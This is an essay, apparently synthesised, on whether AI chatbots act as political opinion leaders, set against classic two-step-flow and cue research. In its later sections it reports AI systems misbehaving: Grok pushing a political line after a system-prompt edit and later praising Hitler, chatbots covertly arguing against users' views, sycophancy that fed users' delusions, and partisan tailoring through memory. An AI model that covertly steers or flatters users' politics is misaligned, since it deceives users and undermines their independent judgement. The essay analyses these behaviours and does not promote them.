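# AI assistants as opinion leaders in political communication

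## Opinion leaders, the two-step flow and political cues

An opinion leader is a person or source that people consult and trust on public questions, and that passes on an interpretation of events along with the information. The term comes from American election research of the 1940s, and scholars of political communication have since applied it to clergy, journalists, party figures and neighbours who read the papers. People now ask chatbots political questions too, and any answer frames the issue by putting some considerations first, using particular words and sources, and leaving things out. Research on human opinion leaders gives some reasons to expect that this framing shifts users' opinions, as a sermon or an editorial might, and some reasons to doubt it.

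### From Erie County to Decatur

In 1940 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential contest between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed the same people more than once to see how voters changed their minds. *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2006), the archived data, covers four groups of about 600 voters each from a stratified random sample of the county. Interviewers returned to three groups only once. They visited the fourth every month from May to November and asked about newspapers, rallies, family and friends as well as the vote.

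The team first compared personal influence with media influence to see which changed more votes. Face-to-face influence turned out to be "alive and kicking", writes Elihu Katz (2015), Lazarsfeld's student and later co-author, in his short retrospective *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* This counted against the theory of mass society, which pictured isolated people at the mercy of whoever owned the newspapers and the radio. The idea that the two channels were connected proved more fruitful. Certain ordinary people, who were politically savvy, self-confident and sociable, picked up ideas from radio and print and passed them on to less active people in their own circle. Lazarsfeld and colleagues called these people opinion leaders and the process the two-step flow.

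The two-step flow was more a hypothesis than a finding. Most people in a random sample of a county do not know one another, so the survey could not observe anything passing between them. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, calls it a "suspicion" that the leaders had followed the campaign in the media more closely than the people they influenced.

In *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld looked for the missing link between opinion leaders and the people they influenced, using fieldwork from Decatur, Illinois. According to Kollár's *Decatur* (2015), the publisher of *True Story*, a magazine for working-class women, paid $20,000 for the study. Advertisers thought little of the magazine's readers, and evidence that those readers influenced other women would have helped the publisher win them over. In 1945, interviewers questioned 718 women about four subjects: household shopping,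 fashion, public affairs and the cinema. A woman counted as an opinion leader on a subject if she said in two separate interviews that someone had recently asked her advice on it, or if she said so in only one but thought she was asked more often than other women. The researchers then tried to find the people whom respondents had named as influencing them or being influenced by them, and so obtained both sides' accounts of some conversations.

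Leaders came from every social level. In household shopping, 27% of high-status women were leaders, compared with 24% of middle-status and 21% of low-status women. The researchers could match 66 shopping leaders with a follower, and two thirds of these leaders had the same status as their follower. The explanation was that a woman looking for advice wants someone with the same budget. Experience mattered more than status. Among women with two or more children, 38% were shopping leaders, compared with 16% to 23% at other stages of life. Sociable women were about two and a half times as likely to lead as the least sociable.

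A leader on one subject was often a follower on another. Young women led in fashion, while other people dominated talk about politics. Katz and Lazarsfeld found that people needed to be interested in a subject to join the conversation at all, but that many interested people influenced nobody. Some later studies did find overlap between subjects, so how far leadership carries over remains in dispute. The dispute has some bearing on chatbots, because people consult them about recipes, tax forms and elections in the same window. Trust earned by helping with a tax form might carry over to questions about an election, although the Decatur results don't show that it must.

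Katz (1957) reviewed the existing studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* and judged the hypothesis largely corroborated and considerably refined. Katz connected influence with the values a person embodies (who one is), competence (what one knows) and social position (whom one knows). Personal ties also bring pressure to conform to the group, and support for those who do. A union member who takes the shop steward's view of a strike, for example, gets information from the steward and also stays on good terms with coworkers.

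Both ways of identifying influence, asking people whether they lead and tracing who influenced whom, depend on people noticing it. Katz lists cases in which they do not, such as when someone imitates a person who is unaware of it, or when a manipulator succeeds because the target never finds out. People can also see influence where there was none. Two friends who come to agree may look like leader and follower when one of them has dropped the friends who disagreed. The same doubts apply when users report that a chatbot did or did not sway them, which is a good reason to prefer experiments that assign people to an answer and measure their opinions afterwards.

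### Many steps, distant leaders, and one step

Later researchers soon complicated the two-step model. Some found that people switch between leading and following depending on the situation. In some surveys, more people call themselves leaders than followers, so leaders may well influence one another. Other researchers found that news reached the public directly from the media, particularly when the news was very big or the audience was not very involved. The resulting model, usually called multi-step flow, is a network in which influence can pass through any number of people and back again.

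The sociologist Todd Gitlin made a more basic complaint in *Media Sociology*: Lazarsfeld's school looked for specific, measurable, short-term changes in individuals and concluded from these that the media mattered little to public opinion. If an opinion leader merely passes on what the newspaper printed, the influence is still the newspaper's. Katz half concedes the point ("Perhaps so") but answers that a leader can also act as a critic who protects the group from what the media tell it, an idea he says is mostly untested. Gitlin's objection applies to chatbots with little change, since a chatbot contributes something of its own when it adds or removes a slant, but not when it passes on the slant of its sources.

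Katz and Lazarsfeld had left celebrities out of their definition of opinion leaders because people do not usually know celebrities personally. But in a study from the same years, Robert Merton had described how the radio singer Kate Smith, who urged Americans to buy War Bonds, became a kind of guiding mother to people she never met. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for an audience's sense of personal contact with a performer. In *Parasocial Opinion Leadership*, Stehr, Rössler and colleagues (2015) combined this idea with the older theory of opinion leadership. A parasocial opinion leader is a media figure whom a viewer has come to trust over many broadcasts and who does at least one of the following for that viewer: makes a complicated subject understandable, gives guidance on a disputed one, or arouses interest in a new one. They argue that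 actual expertise is probably not crucial, because the audience cannot easily check it.

Stehr and colleagues have limited evidence. They interviewed 24 German television viewers for about 40 minutes each about their favourite presenters and politicians, but did not measure opinion before and after. One viewer, a civil engineer, said of the journalist Klaus Bednarz, "Politically, he was just like me." Stehr and colleagues conclude that she wanted confirmation of her beliefs, although she seemed to be seeking information. A trusted source can therefore have a devoted following but change very few minds.

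Bennett and Manheim (2006), by contrast, argued in *The One-Step Flow of Communication* that campaigns could now aim refined messages directly at individuals, with no social circle to discuss or filter them. Opinion leaders would therefore lead less, and would more often reinforce opinions that people already half held than reframe them. The argument concerns society as well as technology. As Bennett and Iyengar point out in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, the two-step flow described a country of dense memberships in parties, churches, unions and service clubs, and many people have since drifted away from such groups. Katz disagreed about the consequence, arguing that a more complicated world probably needs more interpreters and more specialised ones.

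### Cues and the receive-accept model

Political scientists approached a similar subject from the follower's side. A cue signals a source's position, which a person can adopt without weighing any arguments. John Zaller made cues central to *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) restates the book's claim that people often borrow their opinions from public figures they trust, because there are far more issues than most people have time to study. These figures are mostly party leaders, but Zaller also mentions the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh.

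Zaller splits opinion change into two events. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then has to accept it. The chance of change is the product:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that one has received)

People with more political awareness, meaning those who follow politics more closely, are more likely to receive a message that runs against their leanings, but also more likely to resist it because they can tell that it conflicts with what they believe. According to the wording reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, people "tend to resist arguments that are inconsistent with their political predispositions", but only to the extent that they have the contextual information to see the inconsistency.

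Take three voters who all lean against a proposed tax, and a campaign in its favour. The figures are invented.

| Voter's awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The campaign mostly persuades the moderately attentive voter. The inattentive voter would be easy to convince but hardly ever hears the message, and the highly attentive voter hears it but rejects it. If the inattentive voter asks a chatbot about the tax and reads a reply that makes the campaign's case, reception rises to nearly 1. If acceptance stayed at 0.80, the chance that this voter changes their mind would rise from 0.08 to about 0.80. That estimate depends mostly on acceptance staying the same. The voter may trust a chatbot less than a campaigner or may never ask it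 about taxes, and the reply may also give the case against. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing flows of messages, and a balanced reply contains both.

According to Zaller, people can resist an argument when they have information about how it relates to their values. Cueing messages supply that information, for example by identifying an argument as the other party's line or as what the unions want. This implies that a chatbot that sets out a party's argument without naming the party gives its user less basis for resisting it.

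The evidence for reception is stronger than the evidence for acceptance. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both on the Canadian election of 1988, which turned on a free trade agreement with the United States. (RAS stands for receive, accept, sample. Sampling means that people answer a survey from whatever considerations happen to be in mind.) They used interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the campaign. Reception matched Zaller's prediction, with 65% of the most aware third knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not match his prediction, because among voters who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no better at bringing their opinion on the agreement into line with their existing leanings. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that on a hotly debated issue, anyone who gets the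 message can connect it to their values. One election on one issue cannot refute the model, though they cite another researcher's thirteen cases that point the same way.

Zaller himself later questioned how much such opinions matter. Newer work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz gave very strong evidence that voters adopt the positions of their party's presidents and candidates, but showed that they give those positions little weight when choosing whom to support. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," as Zaller puts it. Politicians also choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will accept, so some of their apparent influence on public opinion is really a response to it. A chat with a language model could likewise change someone's answer to a survey question with little effect on their vote, and a study that measures only the survey answer would not detect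 this.

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins gave conditions under which it is reasonable to take a cue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). In their model, a voter is unsure which of two options is better. A speaker, who may be lying, calls one of them "better" or "worse", and the voter is also unsure what the speaker knows and wants. Lupia (2004) explains that the speaker can persuade the voter only if the voter believes the speaker is knowledgeable and shares the voter's interests. Both are necessary because a knowledgeable speaker who wants the opposite outcome has a reason to mislead, and an uninformed one can't help even if well-meaning.

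External conditions can substitute for these qualities. A stranger becomes believable if someone is likely to check the claim, if lying carries a penalty, or if the speaker has visibly put effort or money into making the statement. People also respond to the qualities they perceive in a speaker, so they will follow an ignorant speaker they believe is an expert and ignore an expert they believe is an enemy.

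Users probably see a chatbot as knowledgeable, but its interests are harder for them to judge. Some will see it as a neutral tool with no stake in the issue, and others as the product of a company with a political side. The theory predicts that the same answer will persuade the first group but not the second. Users can check an answer that links to its sources, if they follow the links. The effort behind an answer gives them no reason to trust it, since a chatbot can write a paragraph for either side of a question equally easily.

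### Cue, argument and frame

A chatbot's answer can change a user's opinion through a cue or an argument. Suppose someone asks whether the city should cap rents. If the chatbot replies that the user's party supports the cap, or calls the cap a good idea, and the user adopts that position without thinking further, the user has followed a cue. The user is persuaded by an argument if the chatbot replies that caps discourage new building and the user thinks this over and finds it convincing.

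An answer can frame an issue without taking a stance or reaching a conclusion. A reply about a rent cap might discuss it almost entirely in terms of how many flats get built, quote economists and developers, and give tenants' fear of eviction half a sentence at the end. Even if every statement is accurate, the user may come away thinking of rent caps as a question about construction and judge the next proposal in those terms. Zaller's third term, sampling, suggests that when someone later asks the user for an opinion, the considerations the answer put forward are the ones that come to mind.

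Stehr and colleagues argue that human opinion leaders cannot cleanly separate informing from persuading. Leaders never relay everything they have read, so their choice of what to relay expresses a judgment of what matters. The same holds for a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which can withhold a verdict but must still choose what to present first.

A user who distrusts the source can disregard its cue, and one who knows the subject can rebut its argument, but to resist a frame, a user has to notice what was left out. The three routes also require different experiments. To isolate a cue, a researcher states the position without reasons and varies who is said to hold it. To isolate an argument, the researcher keeps the reasons the same and changes the label on them. To isolate a frame, the researcher compares two answers that both decline to take sides and differ only in what they emphasize.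 An experiment in which a chatbot argues openly for one candidate mixes stance, reasons and emphasis, so any of the three routes could explain a shift in opinion.

### Where a chatbot stands in the chain

When people use a chatbot, information passes from the media to the model, from the model to the user, and from the user to other people. Journalism and other published writing reach the model through its training text and, when it searches the web, through the pages it finds. The model selects from this material and writes an answer for one user, who may repeat some of it to others.

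The chatbot may occupy the opinion leader's place in that chain, between the media and a less attentive person, in which case the main question is whether users trust it and adopt its interpretations. Or it may be one more medium, and its user the opinion leader who passes its content on to others. Who the users are then matters more, since a chatbot that influenced only a few talkative, politically engaged people could still reach many others through them. Bennett and Manheim's one-step flow also partly fits, because the message reaches an individual directly and in a form suited to them, although here the individual asked for it.

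A chatbot differs from the women of Decatur in some ways that could increase its influence and others that could reduce it. It answers when someone wants to know, so the message is likely to be received, and it responds to objections. Stehr and colleagues thought that television figures might influence people less than friends do because a broadcast lacks the flexibility and immediate reward of conversation. A chatbot supplies at least the flexibility. But it has no standing in the user's community. It does not share the user's budget, workplace or congregation, and nobody there will think less of a user who ignores its advice. Of the sources of influence that Katz named in 1957, what one knows applies best to a chatbot, and whom one knows does not apply.

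Privacy can both strengthen and weaken a chatbot's influence. A chatbot's reply usually reaches one reader, with nobody else present to object, whereas rival papers can answer an editorial and a congregation can criticize a sermon on the way home. But privacy also frees the reader from the group pressure that made human opinion leaders effective.

AI assistants also differ from human opinion leaders in scale. Human opinion leaders are numerous, belong to every class and hold different views, so some of their influence cancels out across a country. A single model answers millions of people at once. If its answers consistently leaned one way, effects too small for any single user to notice could add up across the population.

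## The case that chatbots lead political opinion

People who expect chatbots to lead political opinion describe different ways it could happen. Some think people will consult a chatbot as they would a well-informed friend, because it is available and seems knowledgeable. Others focus on ownership, because a few companies decide how chatbots answer and a single decision can reach every user. In early 2026, several writers argued that chatbots would draw the public toward expert opinion, a change they mostly welcomed.

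### A source that people consult

The health communication researchers Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks compared chatbots to opinion leaders in 2024. Health campaigns have long recruited respected local people to pass on advice. The researchers argued that a chatbot has much of what makes those people useful, because anyone can reach it, it seems expert, and people already bring it their questions. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) describes a father with diabetes and high blood pressure who asks Google's Gemini about drug interactions and why his blood sugar is still high after a long walk. Kotran put a similar question about cold remedies to Anthropic's Claude and sent the answer to an emergency physician, who found it reasonable.

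A chatbot qualifies as an opinion leader on almost every subject, including politics, under the Decatur test of who gets asked for advice. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, starts from the two-step flow and suggests that chatbots might be an exception because they seem human and can keep up a personal exchange for months. He imagines French voters asking a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential election's first round, whom they should vote for, given everything they have told it.

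The chatbot's lack of social standing may help it persuade, though it looked like a weakness beside the shop steward or the neighbour. People who are corrected in front of others lose face by admitting they were wrong. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations are generally private and that a chatbot does not compete with its user for prestige, so the user can give way without losing face. The chatbot also answers any number of follow-up questions without becoming irritated.

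But health differs from politics in ways that weaken the comparison. A patient and an adviser normally want the same outcome, so medical advice easily meets Lupia and McCubbins's condition that persuasion requires shared interests. On abortion or taxes, a user has reason to wonder whose side the chatbot is on. Patients also find out, at least sometimes, whether the advice worked, while someone who backs a tax cut because of a chatbot's description may never learn whether the description was fair. And a physician can grade an answer about cold remedies, but no profession has the same standing to grade an answer about whom to vote for. The comparison therefore holds up best for political questions that resemble medical ones, such as how a tariff affects prices or what a candidate has said about pensions, and worst where people disagree about what they want.

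### One change reaches every user

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated things, including a baseball player's salary. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to tighten its review of changes to them.

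At xAI, an edit to a few lines of text changed Grok's replies across a whole social network within hours. A newspaper owner who wanted a new line on South Africa would need editors and reporters to go along with it, just as a church would need its clergy to. The episode shows only how far such an edit can reach, since nobody measured whether the replies changed any reader's opinion. Users spotted the replies at once because they were so out of place. The edit might have lasted much longer if it had changed only what Grok emphasised when people asked about South Africa.

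xAI changed Grok openly two months later. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, the company told the model to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to withdraw many of the changes. So a developer can certainly change a chatbot's politics overnight, but getting exactly the politics it wants, without side effects, is harder.

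*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Metaxa and Engler (2026), argues that such episodes are only the visible part of how companies shape chatbots' political output. In their view this output is never an accident, because companies shape it according to their leaders' goals and the political climate, and they do not consistently disclose changes to system prompts. Metaxa and Engler's project AI Watchman asks models the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more requests about Israel than before. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say that these patterns can't prove that the company made a decision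 to change the responses. But nobody would have seen the patterns without weekly records, because a chatbot's past answers, unlike a newspaper's back issues in a library, can't be recovered unless someone recorded them at the time.

The worry depends on there being few chatbots. The Argument gives reasons to expect this: only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware to train a leading model, and those companies hire from the same few thousand researchers and train on much the same text. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, says the worst case is a world in which one or a handful of entities control the models everyone uses, and so gain the power to "filter the acquisition of knowledge". Roper (2026) says in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that this has already happened, and that the public has merely exchanged media owners for AI owners, who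 care less than the average media house about challenging the powerful.

Outsiders can also influence what chatbots say about politics. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes tests by the *Washington Post* before the American midterm elections of November 2026. ChatGPT cited a website named the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man controls the site, which he built with AI and designed to influence chatbots' answers about the election. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in the second round of tests it also often linked to the Ballot Brief. A citation does not show that the answer or any voter adopted the site's slant. Still, the route from one man through the chatbots to voters is a two-step flow.

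### A pull toward expert opinion

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they make a population's sense of reality diverge or converge. The printing press caused divergence by letting Lutherans spread their ideas in bulk and letting readers compare contradictory texts side by side, and social media now does so by giving each user a separate version of events. Matthews's main example of convergence is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, and with so few competitors, no network gained much by being different.

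Matthews compares chatbots to network television. A social media feed selects whatever will hold each user's attention, while a chatbot is a central system that behaves much the same for everyone until the user gives it some context. Rival companies also train their models on very similar text. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Musk wrote that she had "tried to run people over". When X users asked Grok, Musk's chatbot, it replied that she had not. Matthews reports that three rival companies' models gave similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats.

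Matthews expects people's pictures of the world to move closer together. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams adds that they will converge toward expert opinion. He argues that social media shifted influence from experts and established gatekeepers to the public, which helped populism because voters could find and rally around views that elites had kept out of circulation. Chatbots, he says, "technocratise" by moving influence back toward experts.

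This argument depends heavily on commercial pressure. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would make the product worse and invite lawsuits. Vox gives the example of a law firm, which will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong, even if its answers are entertaining. A company could in theory build a model that reasons carefully about work but flatters its users' political views, but Vox thinks it would be hard to add the bias without damaging the reasoning.

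Williams also expects chatbots to argue the experts' case better than experts do. They can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's particular doubts without the condescension that makes people resent being corrected, according to a summary of the essay by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Williams finds a precedent in the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed a century ago that "intelligence bureaus" should assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and officials. Hvylya notes that Williams also sees the old flaw in this vision, that expert opinion is often biased and wrong.

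In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith gives another reason to expect chatbots to make political opinions converge. Democrats and Republicans mostly talk politics with members of their own party. A chatbot has learned from the writing of both, so the views its users hear are closer to the national average than to that of their own circle. If it persuades them at all, it pulls them toward the middle.

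Smith and Williams expect chatbots to move opinion in different directions. If most economists opposed a rent cap that most of the public supported, Williams's argument implies that chatbots would draw users toward the economists, while Smith's implies that they would draw users toward the public. The way companies make the models supports Williams's argument. The Argument points out that major newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet, and that developers then train the models to agree with mainstream experts.

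Smith cites a study by Renault and colleagues as evidence that chatbots can act as common referees. The study examined 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and its rival Perplexity in 2025. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. This is fairly loose convergence, but human fact-checkers also often disagreed. On a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, and Grok's replies on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time.

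Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, predicts that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power". The paper opens with the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and expected people to take his word for it because he was a scientist. Page's prediction is at least partly compatible with the view that experts will gain from AI. Someone who can question a chatbot about the hydroxychloroquine trials has less need to defer to Raoult, and may end up closer to what most researchers think.

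According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own experience of using the models. He expects an effect "at the margin", since most people pay little attention to politics. He also thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media would.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

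John Burn-Murdoch tried to put numbers on the argument in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026, in a column headed *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. As Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports, he drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the rest of the method. Burn-Murdoch set up language models to play the part of users. He told half of them what to believe, based on the survey data, and left the other half without such instructions. Each simulated user then discussed a range of political subjects with each of the main chatbots. To estimate where the user would end up, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average:

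new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

He concluded that chatbots nudge people from the extremes toward moderate positions closer to those of experts. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right.

It helps to run the formula on two invented voters, who stand at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the chatbot does | Voter who starts at 1 | Voter who starts at 9 | Gap between them |
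|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to both | 1.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Answers 9 to both | 2.6 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Starts from 4 and meets each voter halfway | 1.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Repeats each voter's own view | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The two voters started 8 apart. If the chatbot gives both the same answer, the formula shrinks that gap by a fifth, whatever the answer is and whatever the survey data. The simulation could still show what positions the chatbots take and whether they change their answers to suit the user. Burn-Murdoch's claim about moderation depends on those results, because a chatbot at 9 would have moved the pair toward one extreme.

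Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but the researchers in that study had told their models to persuade people and were comparing ways to do it. Their results do not show that an ordinary user moves a fifth of the way toward a chatbot that is merely answering a question. Rosen-Birch also objects that a language model playing a voter is a poor substitute for a real one, because such models tend to be agreeable and seek consensus. Rosen-Birch adds that the column ignores sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

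The table shows why that last omission matters. In the formula, a flattering chatbot can only slow convergence or, at worst, leave the user's opinion unchanged by repeating it. But a person who hears a good argument for what they already believe may become surer of it or move to a more extreme position. A weighted average of the two positions cannot represent either change.

Burn-Murdoch's claims about social media, the other half of his comparison, are also open to attack. From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) complains that he offers no evidence that social media is populist, and Rosen-Birch notes that he relied on one of his own earlier columns for its polarising effect. His placement of the chatbots may still be roughly right, but he has very little evidence for his estimate of how they affect voters.

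### How far everyone gets the same answer

Matthews had already named sycophancy as the most likely reason the convergence argument would prove wrong. In the worst cases, chatbots have supported users' delusions, drawing them away from a shared reality. Matthews guesses that this happens to a minority of users who have given the chatbot a lot of context, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to train the behavior out, but admits to being unsure of both guesses.

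A newer study, Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), examined a milder and more common form of tailoring. ChatGPT's memory uses a person's earlier conversations to shape later answers. In the last days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. They asked each user's own account the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

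With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread), or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright endorsements, and both came with memory on. The difference seemed to lie in emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. Some individual shifts were much larger. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

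These results are preliminary, and they describe chatbots' answers rather than users' opinions. They contradict the idea that a chatbot tells everyone the same thing, but the differences are small on average, and a Democrat and a Republican would still read mostly the same content. However, companies have been expanding what their chatbots remember, which weakens the convergence argument.

Matthews also questions whether the common picture would be a good one. Network news relied overwhelmingly on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble, because the consensus had changed. Vox argues that if chatbots all repeat what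 experts currently believe, the experts' honest mistakes become harder to detect. Chatbots might also take readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they depend on, which would leave less and less reporting to support the consensus.

### What each argument predicts

Burn-Murdoch's formula is a poor estimate of persuasion, but it clearly separates the three arguments. The comparison with opinion leaders concerns how much weight a user gives to the chatbot. It predicts that users will give the chatbot more weight if they think it knows the subject and is neutral, and more on questions of fact than on questions of value. It does not predict which way opinion will move.

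The argument about ownership concerns who sets the chatbot's position. If it is right, a company that changes its model can move its own users in any direction it likes, but not its rivals' users. In the table, a developer who moves the chatbot from 4 to 9 shifts both voters one point up the scale, and the gap between them stays at 6.4. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can therefore bring users' views closer together while its developer steers them all in one direction.

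Williams's argument implies that no company can hold its chatbot far from expert opinion for long, because the product would suffer. Rival chatbots should then give similar answers and drift back toward expert opinion after a disturbance, and the views of users on the left and right should converge whichever chatbot they use. Grok's history partly fits this, since xAI reversed both of its changes, but both were crude enough to embarrass the company. A more careful attempt seems technically possible. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions, although one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to raise it.

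Researchers cannot distinguish steering from convergence using only the average change in opinion in an experiment. They would also have to measure whether opinions became less spread out, and to compare people who use different companies' chatbots.

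## The case that chatbots do not lead political opinion

Most people who doubt that chatbots lead political opinion accept that a chatbot can change someone's mind, but they doubt that this happens often outside studies that pay people to discuss politics with one. Some argue that unpaid political conversations with chatbots are too rare to matter. Another argument is that a chatbot only does the task its user has chosen. It may also repeat users' own views back to them.

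### Persuasion is scarce outside the laboratory

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI and news at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The essay cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter using language models, compared with $100 using traditional methods. A model can write the argument for almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes toward getting people to read it.

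An earlier essay by Simon, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, compares the fear of persuasive chatbots to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that supposedly swung votes in 2016 with advertisements tailored to individuals. Later research largely debunked those claims. People are generally sceptical of political messages, and they find reasons to discount sources they dislike or stop listening to them. Simon expects people to treat chatbots the same way.

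Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, fit these doubts into Zaller's two steps of receiving a message and accepting it. Reception is a problem because few users ever raise any given political topic. If a chatbot raises one uninvited, users may notice, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa. Acceptance is a problem because the people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The inattentive voter in the tax example would be the easiest to persuade but is also the least likely to ask.

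A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder. Users would then notice the slant more easily, and some might leave. The company could instead slant the chatbot's answers slightly left or right on every topic, but that would give outside auditors more chances to catch it. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, yet left them less willing to keep using it.

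Some researchers who run persuasion experiments share the doubt about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose *Science* study Burn-Murdoch relied on, said it was unclear to what extent people would sustain demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that we should see results by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use models that beat expert human persuaders in studies, but finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab, but warns that it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current models are.

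The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt dramatic campaigns than to doubt a small, steady lean in chatbots' answers. If ordinary answers shifted many people's opinions slightly, nobody would notice without a comparison group.

The best reply to the scarcity argument is that rare exposure can matter when very many people use the same few systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 million voters use chatbots and one in 200 of them asks about a particular ballot measure. If the answers favour a yes vote and persuade 2% of those 250,000 people, the measure gains 5,000 votes, which would decide only an extremely close contest. If one in 20 asks, the measure gains 50,000 votes, enough to decide a contest that is less close. Velez and colleagues concede that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people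 rely on chatbots more.

The reply holds only if the effects point the same way, since a chatbot that persuaded equal numbers of people to vote yes and no would not change the overall result. It is also stronger for a chatbot that leans one way in its ordinary answers than for a company that secretly pushes one issue. The company has to create openings to raise the issue and hide what it is doing, while the chatbot has neither problem because the user raised the subject. The claim that engaged people are the hardest to move rests on the acceptance half of Zaller's model, which performed poorly when applied to the 1988 Canadian election.

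### The user sets the task

People deal with public power largely through language. They have to understand rulings, eligibility rules and official notices, and put grievances into a form institutions recognise, such as an appeal or a complaint. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) argues that chatbots matter to politics mainly because they make this work easier. They explain and translate notices, draft replies and tell users what to do next. Zu calls them political intermediaries, meaning systems that stand between citizens and public life.

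Zu contrasts this with social media, where people speak to an audience and may gain recognition or followers by taking a position. Someone alone with a chatbot gains little by performing and wants a usable explanation or a finished letter.

The argument makes three predictions:

- People should bring politics to chatbots regularly, but mostly for practical help, and much less often to argue or mobilise.
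- The subjects should extend well beyond elections and parties to courts, benefits, taxes and government offices. Longer conversations should turn political more often, and conversations that users choose to publish should contain more opinion, because publishing adds an audience.
- A major political event should change the small opinionated part of this use more than the practical part.

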